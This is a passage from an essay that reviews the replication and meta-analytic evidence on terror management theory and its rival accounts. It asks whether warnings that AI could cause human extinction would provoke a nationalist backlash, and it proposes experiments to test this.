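Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues replotted Burke's 277 effects and found that smaller studies tended to have larger effects, as one would expect if small studies were published only when their results were striking. More results also fell just past the threshold for significance than anywhere else. Yen and Cheng had already found signs of bias in the same data in 2013, at least among the studies by one American team, which consistently reported above-average effects.

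The success rate is also suspiciously high. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who helped develop one of the correction methods below, discusses it in *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?*, a post on his blog, Replication Index. In a set of studies that Chen's team had coded by hand, 95 per cent of the tests of the main hypothesis were significant. Even if Burke's average were exactly right, experiments with 28 people per group should produce a significant result only about 79 per cent of the time.

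Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, including Burke, gathered 61 experiments, 12 of them unpublished, on the idea that people reminded of death follow whichever social norm is on their mind (*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, 2022). Almost all of the 49 published experiments had effects in the predicted direction. Of the unpublished ones, five had effects in the predicted direction, six had effects in the opposite direction and one had an effect of exactly zero, for a simple average of −0.06. Two of the co-authors supplied nearly all of the unpublished experiments, so these may not be typical of what other laboratories left unpublished, but the contrast with the published ones is large. The average effect across all 61 experiments was 0.34, and after correction for bias it fell to between −0.36 and 0.15, depending on the method.

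### Four ways to correct for the missing studies

The simplest correction uses the link between the size of a study and the size of its effect. An analyst plots each effect against its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is and shrinks as the sample grows, then fits a trend to estimate the effect expected in an infinitely large study. The most common version, PET, fits a straight line, and a variant called PEESE fits a curve.

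This method works only if selective reporting is why small studies have larger effects. Researchers who expect a weak effect may recruit more people. The effects in large studies would then really be smaller, and the line would overcorrect. The method also needs some large studies to anchor the line, as Schimmack (2026) points out in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, and research on mortality salience has few of them.

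A selection model describes more explicitly what went missing. The analyst usually assumes that the true effects in different studies follow a bell curve, then looks for the average, the spread and the rate of unreported failures that would best reproduce the published results. When Rodríguez-Ferreiro's team applied such a model to Burke's data, the average correlation fell from .35 to .22 (interval .14 to .30), or from about 0.75 to 0.45 standard deviations. Schindler and colleagues cite corrected estimates of 0.32 and 0.61 for the same data. A drop of 0.30 is large for psychology, where the average bias was 0.13 according to *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022), a survey of over 68,000 meta-analyses in four fields. These figures still leave a fair-sized effect.

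P-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in *P-Curve*, uses only significant results, so researchers don't have to guess about unpublished failures. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. When there is no effect, p-values below .01 are as common as those between .04 and .05, but a real effect makes very low values more common. If studies have a 46 per cent chance of detecting an effect, there should be about six p-values below .01 for every one between .04 and .05.

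A surplus of very low p-values shows that at least some of the effects are real, but not which ones or whether they are large enough to matter. Researchers who keep trying new analyses until one gives a p-value below .05, a practice called p-hacking, produce a surplus of values just under .05 instead. Analysts can also use p-curve to estimate the studies' average power, or chance of detecting the effect, but they have to assume that power is similar in every study.

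Z-curve does not make that assumption. The analyst converts each significant result into a z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence and has a significance threshold of 1.96. The analyst then finds the mixture of weak and strong studies that best fits the scores. The expected replication rate is the share of the significant studies that would be significant again if the same researchers repeated them exactly with new participants. The expected discovery rate is the share of all studies run, including unpublished ones, that should have been significant. If no effect were real, this rate would be 5 per cent.

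The discovery rate is the less certain of these two figures because it depends on unreported studies. Soto and Schimmack (2026) acknowledge in *An Average Power Primer* that z-curve assumes researchers left out non-significant results but did not otherwise distort the record much. If researchers also p-hacked, the extra results just past the significance threshold would make the estimates too low.

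### Why Chen's team got conflicting answers

Chen and colleagues applied these and other methods to between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. PET gave an average effect of −0.11, which would mean that reminders of death had a slight effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The selection model gave 0.36. P-curve showed that some effects were real but put average power at only 25 per cent, and z-curve put the replication rate at 19 per cent and the discovery rate at 8 per cent.

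They concluded that some of the studies had found real effects, which varied widely, but that most studies had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise replicators to assume an effect of r = .18, about half of Burke's figure, and to follow expert guidance on the procedure strictly. They suggest using 200 people per group.

Some of the conflict came from the data, as Schimmack shows in Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025). Chen's team had coded the literature in two ways, once as effect sizes and once as the result of each study's main test. They used the effect sizes for PET and the selection model, and the main tests for p-curve and z-curve. Schimmack tried the methods on both sets, leaving out the more complicated designs from the main-test data, and got these average effects in standard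 deviations:

| Method | Effect-size data | Main-test data |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with a straight line (PET) | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Regression with a curve (PEESE) | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Selection model | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Z-curve, significant results only | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The methods agree much better on the main-test data. PET and the selection model both estimate an average close to zero across all studies. Z-curve's estimate is higher, at 0.26, because it covers only the significant results, which tend to come from studies of larger effects.

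In a later Replication Index post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack blames a coding error for the difference between the two sets. He says Chen's team entered some F-values, a common test statistic, as if they were t-values. In a two-group experiment F is the square of t, so a modest t of 2.5 would be entered as 6.25. With 28 people per group, that turns an effect size of 0.67 into 1.67.

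If Schimmack is right, the recommended r of .18 is too high, because it comes from the selection model's 0.36. His own estimates from the main-test data were 0.12 with z-curve and 0.17 with a selection model. The results of *Many Labs 4* also fit a lower figure better. With 200 people per group, an experiment would detect an effect of 0.36 about 95 per cent of the time, but an effect of 0.15 only about a third of the time.

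### Could all the published effects be false?

In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, Schimmack refits z-curve to the main-test data and gets a discovery rate of 11 per cent, with an interval from 5 to 21. The lower bound is the rate that chance alone would produce. He argues that methods that allow for selection largely agree, and that over 800 significant results provide no credible evidence for any of the hypotheses tested.

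He supports this with a formula for the largest share of significant results that could be false. If 1,000 experiments have a discovery rate of 11 per cent, 110 of them are significant. The false share is largest if every experiment on a real effect succeeds, because then the fewest experiments can have been on real effects. In that case, about 63 experiments would have tested real effects and the other 937 would have tested effects that do not exist. Five per cent of those 937, or about 47, would be significant by chance, which is 43 per cent of the 110. With a discovery rate of 21 per cent, the maximum would be 20 per cent, and with a rate of 5 per cent, all the significant results could be false.

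The claim that no method rules out zero is too strong. If every effect were zero, exact repetitions would succeed at most 5 per cent of the time, but Soto and Schimmack put the replication rate at 19 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 25. P-curve also indicates that some effects are real. Schimmack's selection model for the main-test data gave an average of only 0.10, but its interval, from 0.07 to 0.13, still excludes zero. That result is not decisive, because his own simulations suggest that intervals from such models are too narrow, at least for the amount of bias. But his figures fit a literature with a few real effects and many false ones at least as well as one with no real effects.

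Chen's team believes something close to this but is more hopeful about it. They argue that an average over such varied research reveals little about a typical study, because it mixes well-designed experiments with poor ones. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes the same complaint about meta-analyses in general. For example, it is hard to put the amount of hot sauce participants give someone on the same scale as their ratings of a patriotic essay. Chen's team also notes that studies published after psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011 seem to have somewhat higher statistical power.

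Schimmack replies that studies published after 2015 still leave open the possibility that every finding is false. After he accounted for sample size, newer studies did not provide stronger evidence than older ones.

A replication rate of 19 per cent is poor in any case. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 55 per cent of 274 published claims replicated. The comparison is a little unfair, because those replications used samples large enough to make detecting the original effects almost certain, whereas z-curve estimates the replication rate at the original sample sizes.

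### Do the effects vary, and which studies are sound?

The hopeful view depends on the effects really differing from study to study. A low average is no reason to give up on the theory if a few designs work well and the rest don't, but if every study has the same tiny effect, there is no good design to find.

Chen's team bases its claim of wide variation on the selection model, which implies that 95 per cent of true effects lie between −1.05 and 1.77, from a strong effect in the wrong direction to an enormous one in the right direction. With an average of 0.36 and that much spread, about 31 per cent of the true effects would be negative, meaning that thinking about death did the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Only 2 per cent of the estimates in the data were negative.

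Schimmack doubts that the missing negative effects ever existed. He argues that researchers who found a strong reversal would probably have changed their prediction and published it, and that the model implies these effects only because a wide bell curve has to extend below zero. When he adjusted the model to allow negative results to be the least likely to be reported, the average went from 0.36 to −0.34. The estimate is not much use to either side, because one reasonable adjustment changes its sign.

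But Schimmack has not been consistent about the variation. In the *R.I.P.* post on Replication Index, he could not reject the possibility that all but 15 of the studies had the same low power, and he said there was no evidence of substantial variation. In 2026 he and Soto wrote that the gap between the replication rate and the discovery rate indicates that studies do vary in power. The safest conclusion is that effects vary much less than Chen's selection model implies, though they may still vary to some extent.

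The 15 exceptions have z-scores above 6, too extreme for luck or p-hacking to explain. They are the obvious place to look for real effects, but Schimmack warns that calculation errors or fraud can also produce such scores.

In an earlier version of *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen's team ran a preregistered p-curve analysis of 860 studies. They found higher power in studies that were more recent, had more than one delay before the outcome was measured or tested a simple effect of death reminders. Power was lower when the researchers predicted that the effect would depend on something else, such as a person's self-esteem. These are useful leads, but studies with several delays may differ from the others in many ways, and the replication by Rife and colleagues gave no reason to think that a delay helps.

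In *Psychologists Have Been Wrong About Death For 40 Years* (July 2025), the psychologist Michael Inzlicht accused his friend Steven Heine, one of Chen's co-authors, of motivated reasoning. Inzlicht said he had once done the same. In 2015, when other researchers were attacking ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, he co-wrote a paper that used every statistical tool available. The effect was "modest, tiny, or nonexistent" depending on the analysis, but he and his co-authors still concluded that it might be real.

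A week later Inzlicht published Heine's rebuttal as *The Reports of Terror Management Theory’s Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. In his introduction, Inzlicht called it a thoughtful defence and admitted that he may have got a little carried away.

Schimmack also has a stake in z-curve being right, so motives do not settle much here, and the comparison with ego depletion is more useful. A simple average of published studies put the ego depletion effect at about 0.6, but Schimmack's 2025 post on Replication Index reports that bias correction and credible replications reduced it to below 0.1, or possibly to zero. Estimates of terror management effects may shrink similarly, although replicators have repeated only a few of the field's hundreds of experiments. Anyone who cites the published successes to predict a nationalist backlash against extinction warnings should say which experiments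 they trust and why. Neither Schimmack nor Chen's team can yet provide a list of reliable ones.

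## Is it death that causes these reactions, or a threat to meaning, control or certainty?

Even if some of the published effects are real, something other than the thought of death may cause them. A person who writes about dying may also think about unfinished plans, people they will leave behind and events they cannot control. An extinction warning can raise all these worries, because it suggests that the future may be pointless, unpredictable and beyond anyone's control. Several groups of psychologists have argued that worries like these produce worldview defence, and that thinking about death is just an effective way to provoke them. If they are right, people who issue warnings might avoid a nationalist backlash without playing down the danger, for example by explaining what governments can do about it.

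### The case for death

The theory's founders anticipated this objection, so they compared thoughts of death with thoughts of dental pain. In *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution*, Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007) list many other unpleasant topics that experimenters have since used for comparison, including paralysis, losing a limb, social exclusion, failing an exam, uncertainty and the death of a loved one. They conclude that none of these has the same effect as thinking about one's own death.

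They also argue that a threat can bring death to mind even when nobody mentions it. In experiments by Jeff Schimel and three colleagues, Canadians whose view of Canada had been attacked thought of death-related words more easily, but not other negative words. So terror management theory can still explain why people get defensive when someone insults their country.

Hart (2019), in *What's Death Got to Do With It?*, points out that these two arguments conflict. The prospect of failing an exam threatens a student's self-esteem, which, according to the theory, should bring death to mind and so lead to worldview defence. If students who think about exams show no defence, that is a problem for the theory, yet its supporters count it as evidence that death is special. They could reply that the exam question was too mild to threaten anyone's self-esteem, but then it was a poor comparison for death.

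### Meaning

Heine, Proulx and Vohs (2006), in *The Meaning Maintenance Model*, propose that people need the world to fit their expectations. They define meaning as any expected connection, such as the one between snow and cold, or between who someone was ten years ago and who they are now. When an event breaks a connection, people feel uneasy, and they may recover by affirming another belief that is still intact, even one unrelated to the event. Death is an extreme case because it ends every connection between a person and the world. But the model also implies that watching a surreal film (Heine and colleagues suggest *Mulholland Drive*) should make people a little more defensive.

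Proulx and Heine tested this idea in *The Case of the Transmogrifying Experimenter*. While a student filled in a questionnaire, the experimenter went to a filing cabinet, stepped back and let an identically dressed woman take her place. About 90 per cent of students did not notice. They then set a bond for a woman charged with prostitution, as judges had done in the first terror management study. Students who had met both experimenters and students who had written about death set bonds that were on average 0.70 standard deviations higher than those of a control group. These two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

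A second experiment, with two male experimenters, again produced higher bonds. In a third, every student experienced the switch after drinking iced tea that supposedly contained a herbal extract. Those who had read that the extract could cause mild anxiety set lower bonds than those who had read that it had no side effects. Proulx and Heine think the students warned of anxiety blamed the drink for their unease and so had no need to affirm their morals. But the experiment had no group without the switch, so the story about the drink might have lowered the bonds by itself.

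A defender of terror management theory could say that the switch brought death to mind. Proulx and Heine tested this in their second experiment. Students completed an average of 1.04 word fragments with death-related words after the switch, compared with 1.19 in the control group. Proulx and Heine acknowledge that a more sensitive measure might have shown an increase. Their test could hardly have found one, because it included only 46 people, and detecting an increase as small as the one Rife and colleagues found after people wrote about death would take around 500 per group.

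The experiments also used small samples, like the research they challenge. They included 81, 46 and 52 students, or about 23 to 27 per group, slightly fewer than the average in terror management studies. The comparison between the switch and the death questions therefore has a margin of error of about 0.55 standard deviations either way, so one could easily have a much larger effect than the other. The effect in the second experiment was about 0.9 standard deviations, over ten times what *Many Labs 4* found for writing about one's own death. An effect that large would be surprising from an event that hardly anyone noticed, even allowing for the different outcome.

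Hart's simpler objection is that people often enjoy having their expectations broken. For example, he is not upset when a spicy chicken tikka masala doesn't give him the heartburn he expected. He also cites evidence that people who expect little from their relationships become less defensive, rather than more, when they imagine someone loving and supporting them. Routledge and Vess (2012), in *More than meets the eye*, add that the model does not explain why people prefer some meanings to others. Read strictly, the model predicts that someone convinced that AI will kill everyone should become defensive on learning that it won't.

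### Uncertainty

Kees van den Bos, a Dutch psychologist, argues that people rely on their worldview when they feel uncertain. Heine and colleagues report that he and his co-workers asked some people to describe how they feel when they are uncertain and asked others about their own death. Both groups became angrier about unfair treatment than a control group did.

Ian McGregor, a Canadian psychologist, reached a similar view. In a 2001 experiment, he and his colleagues disrupted people's sense of continuity over time, and those people then favoured their own group as much as people who had thought about death. McGregor later attributed the unease behind such reactions to conflict between a person's goals. People escape the conflict, he argued, by committing strongly to something they feel sure about, such as a political or religious conviction.

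Terror management theorists reply that experimenters have used uncertainty as a comparison topic and found no worldview defence. The two camps have therefore reported opposite results from similar topics. Hart suggests that nobody has worked out how to make different threats equally strong, so each comparison depends on how vividly the experimenters presented each threat.

Small samples alone may explain the conflicting results. If uncertainty increased defence by 0.4 standard deviations, about one in three experiments with 28 people per group would find a significant effect. Researchers who believe death is special could take the other two-thirds as support for their view, while their rivals could publish the third that found an effect.

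If the uncertainty account is right, a warning that AI "may" or "could" cause human extinction might make readers more defensive than a confident prediction of it. This is because nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction, whereas people know that they will die, though not when.

### Control

The psychologist Immo Fritsche and his colleagues developed group-based control theory, which Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen set out in *The Effect of Climate Change Threat on Public Attitudes*. The theory assumes that people need to feel they can affect the important things in their lives. When they feel helpless as individuals, they think of themselves more as members of a group, because a group can do things that one person cannot. They follow its norms more closely and turn against people who seem to weaken it. The reaction should be strongest when they also doubt that the group can cope, because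 they then have more need to show that it can act.

Fritsche's team found that people reminded of how little control they have over their lives identified more strongly with their nation. In another of the team's experiments, published in 2008, people who thought about a death outside their control defended their group more than people who thought about a death they chose for themselves. Both sets of participants had thought about dying, so thoughts of death alone cannot explain the difference. *Control Motivation and Collective Identity*, a record of the team's work from the German research funder DFG, also lists cross-cultural replications of this result.

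Comparable experiments support terror management theory. Landau and colleagues describe three studies by Mark Dechesne and others, in two of which people read an article about near-death experiences. Some read that these experiences show that consciousness survives death, and others that they are a by-product of the brain shutting down. After thinking about death, people who had read that death is the end were keener to believe flattering feedback about their personality, but those who had read about an afterlife were not. This is hard for Fritsche to explain, because an afterlife gives people no more control over when or how they die. It is easier for Heine to explain, because an afterlife also makes life seem more meaningful.

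The control account has some support from larger studies. In three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,738 White British people, Shanaah and colleagues found that a climate warning increased hostility to some minorities among people who thought Britain could do little about climate change, but did not increase hostility to minorities overall. They found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of the first experiment and again in the other two.

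### Allies

Navarrete, Kurzban and colleagues (2004), in *Anxiety and Intergroup Bias*, argue that people automatically show loyalty to their group and its beliefs when they face a problem that allies could help to solve. They attribute this response to evolution, because for much of the human past a person in trouble needed other people's help, and showing loyalty was one way to get it. Navarrete and Fessler (2006), in *Disease avoidance and ethnocentrism*, apply the same reasoning to the threat of infection.

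In one experiment, Navarrete's team asked people to imagine a burglary at their home, being cut off from family and friends, or their own death. All three groups were more hostile than a control group to someone who had written an essay against the United States. In *Death Concerns and Other Adaptive Challenges* (2005), Costa Ricans who imagined being isolated, or needing help with a shared task, became more supportive of their group's ideology, but those who thought about death did not. A study with Americans had similar results.

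If this account is correct, some terror management experiments used the wrong comparison topics. McCabe and Erdem, for instance, compared people who wrote about death with people who wrote about social exclusion. Writing about exclusion should also have made people defend their group, so the comparison would have hidden part of the effect of writing about death.

The coalition theorists also think it unlikely that humans evolved a fear so disabling that they need cultural beliefs to suppress it. As AlphaPsy's *Is terror management theory dying?* (2007) explains, they regard anxiety as a useful signal that, like pain, makes people deal with danger. A commenter on the post replied that anxiety can be useful and still so unpleasant that people want to get rid of it. That seems right, so the evolutionary argument cannot settle the matter without experiments.

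Some experiments fit the death account better, and others fit the coalition account, in which people who think about death look for allies. Landau and colleagues cite studies in which people who had thought about death identified less with their own group if belonging to it reflected badly on them. People looking for allies should be less selective than that. But Heine and colleagues describe a study in which people who had thought about death preferred sitting with others to sitting alone, even when the others held opposite beliefs. This looks more like seeking company than defending a worldview. Neither account easily explains why an unnoticed change of experimenter should matter.

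### Are the rivals on firmer ground?

Most of these accounts grew out of attempts to explain why thoughts of death increase worldview defence, so the failed replications are a problem for them too. Writing about death should threaten people's sense of meaning, control and certainty, but it had little or no effect in *Many Labs 4*. The Costa Rican result, in which death had no effect but isolation did, is an exception. A supporter of a rival account could also argue that the writing task is too weak.

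Selective reporting may have inflated the rival theories' results as well, since much of their evidence dates from before the reforms that began in 2011. Fritsche co-wrote the sceptical meta-analysis of social norms by Schindler and colleagues, even though his own theory predicts that people follow norms more closely when they lose control.

Hart doubts that experiments can ever isolate the effect of death, because anything that reminds people of it also threatens their relationships, self-esteem and sense of meaning. But researchers can keep the reminder of death the same and change something else, as Fritsche's and Dechesne's teams did. The same method would work with a warning about AI.

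### One warning, five predictions

Suppose volunteers read this invented message: "Within ten years, AI could escape human control and kill everyone, including you. Nobody knows how likely this is, and no government has a plan to stop it." A few minutes later, they rate an essay praising their country and another criticising it. The accounts disagree about why the message would make the volunteers defensive and what would calm them down.

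| Account | What makes readers defensive | What should reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Being reminded that they will die | Evidence of an afterlife |
| Meaning | A future that clashes with their expectations | Affirming another belief they value |
| Uncertainty | Not knowing how likely disaster is | A firm estimate, even a bad one |
| Control | Feeling that neither they nor their country can act | A credible plan that their country can carry out |
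| Coalition | A danger for which they might need allies | Knowing that friends and neighbours would help |

Other volunteers could read a version in which their government has a credible plan, with inspectors who can shut down any dangerous AI system. On the control account, these volunteers should defend their country less than the first group did, because they have evidence that it can act. They should defend it about as much as the first group on the death account, because they have still read that AI could kill them.

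The comparison would be fair only if both versions gave the same chance of disaster. Otherwise, the plan might calm readers by making death seem less likely. The plan might also make the future feel more certain, so a third group could read that a foreign government has the plan. These readers would have the same information about what will happen, but no evidence that their own country is in control.

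Telling readers that nobody can do anything about extinction would distinguish the control account from the coalition account. The control account predicts that they would defend their group especially strongly. Under the coalition account, they would have less reason to do so because allies could not help, although a reaction that evolved to deal with ordinary dangers might occur anyway.

Any such experiment would need far more participants than the experiments that started the dispute. If the original warning increased defence by 0.2 standard deviations and the government's plan halved that increase, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

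## Does the thought of human extinction work like the thought of one's own death?

The rival accounts differ on what upsets people but are largely the same on how people recover. Someone who feels threatened turns to something still intact, such as a country, a moral code or a circle of allies. Human extinction would destroy all of these along with the person. An extinction warning is therefore an awkward case for terror management theory, because it reminds readers that they will die and also takes away one of the comforts that, according to the theory, normally help them cope with that thought.

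A woman who learns that she has a fatal illness can still tell herself that her children will remember her, or that her country will be there in a hundred years. If she learns that humanity will die out too, she loses this symbolic immortality, but she may still hope for heaven.

The theory therefore predicts that two people who are equally afraid of dying will react differently to the same warning, depending on how they expect to live on. Someone who expects to go to heaven can believe the warning without giving up that hope, whereas someone who hopes to live on through a novel or through grandchildren has a strong reason to reject it. As with Dechesne's experiments on the afterlife, the meaning account could make a similar prediction, but the control account hardly could.

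Symbolic immortality apparently needs only a long future, though the theory does not specify how long. Few people expect their country to exist forever, and the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, yet this does not seem to make people enjoy having grandchildren any less. A reader's legacy could last several generations if extinction came in 2200, but would have almost no time if it came within ten years.

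It is also unclear who counts as a survivor. A reader who thinks of AI as humanity's offspring might feel that part of human culture would live on in it, but nobody could feel that about extinction by an asteroid. This is speculation, but if it is right, some AI enthusiasts will find extinction warnings less disturbing than the argument implies.

### Do people need their country to last?

The argument also assumes that people take comfort in their country partly because they expect it to outlive them. Scott (2019), in *Awareness and Athanasia*, a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, pointed out that researchers had little direct evidence for this. People who praise their country after thinking about death might only want to feel better about themselves, without considering the distant future. Scott reasoned that if a country's permanence comforts people, those who have just thought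 about death should expect their country to last longer than other people do.

In Scott's first study, 102 Canadian students wrote about either death or dental pain. After filler questionnaires, they read about cliodynamics, a field that tries to predict the rise and fall of societies from historical data. They then marked on a line from 0 to 10,000 years how long they thought Canada would exist. In the planned analysis, writing about death did not significantly lengthen their estimates, and its effect was not significantly larger among those who felt strongly Canadian.

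Scott then compared the third of students who felt most Canadian with the third who felt least Canadian. In the first group, the average estimate was 6,520 years after writing about death and 3,187 years after writing about dental pain. In the second, it was just under 4,500 years either way. Scott rightly advises caution about this result. Researchers who regroup participants after the planned test has failed are more likely to find a difference by chance.

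The second study, with 272 Americans recruited online, is more relevant to the argument about extinction because Scott also asked about belief in an afterlife. Writing about death again had no significant effect overall. But among people who identified strongly with the United States and doubted that there was an afterlife, those who had written about death expected the country to last nearly 2,000 years longer than those who had not. Writing about death made no significant difference among strong identifiers who believed in an afterlife. This fits the idea that people who expect an afterlife have less need for their country to last.

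The evidence for this pattern is thin. The p-value was .03, and the interval for the 2,000-year increase ran from about 100 to 3,800 years. Scott also sorted participants by their belief in an afterlife, which they reported only at the end of the experiment. By then, writing about death had lowered that belief among those who identified strongly as American and slightly raised it among the others. Scott recommends repeating the study with the belief measured beforehand.

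On average, participants in the second study expected the United States to last about another 2,850 years, a figure that is useful even if the study's main result is a fluke. The slider went up to 10,000, which probably encouraged high answers, but many people evidently imagine a very long future for their country. A warning that humanity may have ten years left contradicts that expectation as well as their expectations about their own lives.

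### Who accepts that humanity will end?

*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct test of the argument. In five studies, the researchers asked people to evaluate a scientific article predicting the end of humanity. Participants thought the research was about personality and how people judge scientific articles. To avoid arousing suspicion, the researchers had asked about participants' religious beliefs in a separate survey weeks earlier.

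In the first study, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who did not. This is only a correlation, and believers might have been more willing to agree with any scientific article. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting* (Levesque, 2016) describes a second study that checked for this, in which 81 participants also read a scientific article on an unrelated subject. Believers and non-believers accepted that article about equally, but believers were again more accepting of the one about the end of humanity.

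The second study does not rule out a simpler explanation than protection from the fear of death. Christianity and Islam both teach that the world will end. A person who grew up hearing about the Last Judgement may find the end of humanity easier to imagine than an atheist does, whether or not the idea of a soul comforts them.

The third study helps with this problem because the researchers changed what believers were thinking about. They reasoned that most people who believe in a soul also want to leave a mark on the world. Before reading the article, some of the 80 participants therefore filled in a questionnaire that brought symbolic immortality to mind. Strong believers who had filled it in agreed with the article less than strong believers who had not. A religious upbringing cannot explain that difference, since both groups were religious.

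In the fourth study, with 144 participants, the team tested whether an ordinary reminder of death would do the same. Some participants thought about symbolic immortality, some about their own death and some about severe dental pain. Among strong believers, the symbolic immortality group agreed with the article significantly less than the death group, and less than the dental pain group.

Of the five studies, this one is the most relevant to whether an extinction warning is just another reminder of death. Believers became more resistant when they thought about their legacy, which extinction would take from them. Thinking about their own death did not make them as resistant, which suggests that losing a legacy is a separate threat.

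In the fifth study, with 74 participants, Lifshin and colleagues tested whether people rejected the article because they were worried about their families. They moved the end of humanity to between 50 and 200 years away, so that readers' friends and relatives, and even the children and grandchildren they expected to have, would supposedly not die in it. They found the same pattern as before. But the change did not remove the worry completely, because a reader aged 20 could easily be alive in 50 years, and any children they had almost certainly would be.

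All three experiments with the symbolic immortality questionnaire succeeded, which is surprising given their size. The questionnaire had its effect among strong believers, and if they made up about half of each sample, the comparisons involved roughly 20 people per group. With groups that small, an experiment has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so three in a row would succeed only about once in 25 attempts. Even if the true difference were 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, all three would succeed only about a third of the time. The effect may be very large, but the team may also have been lucky, or may have left out analyses that did not work, as many psychologists did at the time.

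A larger test would not be difficult. With 350 strong believers, half of whom filled in the questionnaire, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to guess that believers and non-believers will respond differently to an extinction warning, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Even a successful replication would leave some doubt about the cause. People who have just thought about what they hope to leave behind have an extra reason to dislike the article, and they may simply be reluctant to believe bad news about something they value. A novelist can hope to have readers in 2150 without being afraid of death. To test the role of death more directly, researchers could measure death-thought accessibility after people read the article. If belief in a soul offers protection, accessibility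 should rise less among believers than among others.

### Does extinction weaken worldview defence?

Lifshin's team measured whether people accepted a prediction, which says little about whether reading it would make them more supportive of their country. Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) studied worldview defence itself in *Apocalypse Now*. They showed people an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video, with or without a reminder of death.

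Death-thought accessibility was highest among people who had both watched the apocalyptic video and received the reminder of death. Yet the video lowered worldview defence among people who had received the reminder, which suggests that more thoughts of death do not always lead to more worldview defence.

The destructive video is an important comparison because scenes of ruin might weaken people's patriotism even if humanity survives. In an earlier conference poster, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense* (2024), the same team reported that the destructive video did not produce this combination of more thoughts of death and weaker worldview defence. They concluded that the effect is limited to thoughts about human extinction.

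The result supports the prediction that people have less reason to defend their nation if it is going to disappear. It is evidence against the prediction that such a complete threat will make them defend it more fiercely. If the result holds up, people who issue extinction warnings have less reason to fear a nationalist backlash than the standard theory implies.

Rihs and colleagues explain the result by arguing that thoughts of extinction increase proximal defences, which are direct responses to conscious thoughts of death, but undermine distal ones such as worldview defence. The claim about distal defences follows from the argument about symbolic immortality. The claim about proximal defences is less convincing, because in the usual version of the theory, having death on one's mind is what makes a defence necessary, not a defence itself.

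A simpler explanation, also consistent with the theory, is that worldview defence normally makes death-related thoughts subside, but if extinction makes that defence useless, people will not attempt it and the thoughts will persist. Researchers could test this by measuring death-thought accessibility before and after people have had a chance to defend their worldview. If this explanation is right, accessibility should fall among people who have thought only about their own death and stay high among those who have thought about extinction.

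The lower defence could also have a cause unrelated to immortality. Someone who has just watched a depiction of the end of the world may find rating scales trivial and give everything a middling score, which would look like a loss of enthusiasm for their own culture. Researchers could test this by including questions unrelated to worldview and seeing whether those answers also move towards the middle.

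In large experiments that failed to replicate the basic effect, reminders of death caused little or no increase in worldview defence. This makes it hard to conclude that the thought of extinction cancels such an increase, which is the natural reading of the finding, because there was hardly any increase to cancel. If a reminder normally increased defence by 0.2 standard deviations and an apocalyptic video removed the increase completely, researchers would need about 785 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, or about 4,700 in total for a design with six groups.

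The finding about death-related thoughts also needs replicating. In *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?*, Leung, Chew and Caltabiano (2024) divided 203 people among four conditions: the standard questions about death, a severe pandemic, a mild pandemic and dental pain. Even the standard questions had no significant effect on how many word fragments people completed with death-related words. A study with about 50 people per group could easily miss an effect as small as the one Rife and colleagues found, so this does not contradict the Swiss result, but it does show how hard such effects are to detect. Rihs does not seem to have published a follow-up, judging by the publications listed on the University of Lucerne's *Dr. Michael Rihs* page.

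Applying the result to AI requires a further inference, because defence dropped among people who had also been reminded separately of their own death. A newspaper reader gets only the warning, which may not make them think of their own death.

Researchers could more easily isolate the effect of losing symbolic immortality by using two articles that gave readers the same chance of dying. In one, a disaster would kill everybody. In the other, it would kill nearly everybody, but a few million people would survive and rebuild, with their libraries and languages intact. Any difference in worldview defence would then have to come from what happened to everyone else. Some of it might come from sympathy for the survivors or relief that anyone survived, so the researchers would also need to ask readers about these feelings.

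### When the end of the world is part of the worldview

Some people's worldview teaches that humanity will end, whereas the argument so far treats that end as a threat to a worldview from outside. A Christian who expects the events of the Book of Revelation would defend their beliefs by insisting that the end is coming, and someone who told them the world was safe would be criticizing those beliefs.

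Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance (2018), in *Death and end times*, tested whether thoughts of death strengthen belief in religious prophecies about the end of the world. A reminder of death increased this belief among people who scored higher on religious fundamentalism and reduced it among those who scored lower. One version of terror management theory predicts this polarisation.

The researchers controlled who received the reminder of death, so they could measure its causal effect on each group. But they did not control who was a fundamentalist, and fundamentalists differ from other people in many ways, including how often they hear sermons about the end times. Any of these differences could explain their reaction. The polarisation also needs confirming in a larger study, because Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no sign of it when they measured patriotism.

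A religious apocalypse differs from extinction by AI because, in most versions, the righteous are saved, so the believer gains immortality when the world ends. A fundamentalist might still read a warning about AI as a sign that the prophecy is coming true, or might dismiss it in the belief that only God can end the world. The experiment does not show which reaction is more likely, since it was about prophecy rather than a danger that people might prevent.

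In a much larger study, *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) examined how beliefs about the end of the world relate to views on risks of that kind. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 Americans in a preregistered survey. The questionnaire covers people's beliefs about how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal influence they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

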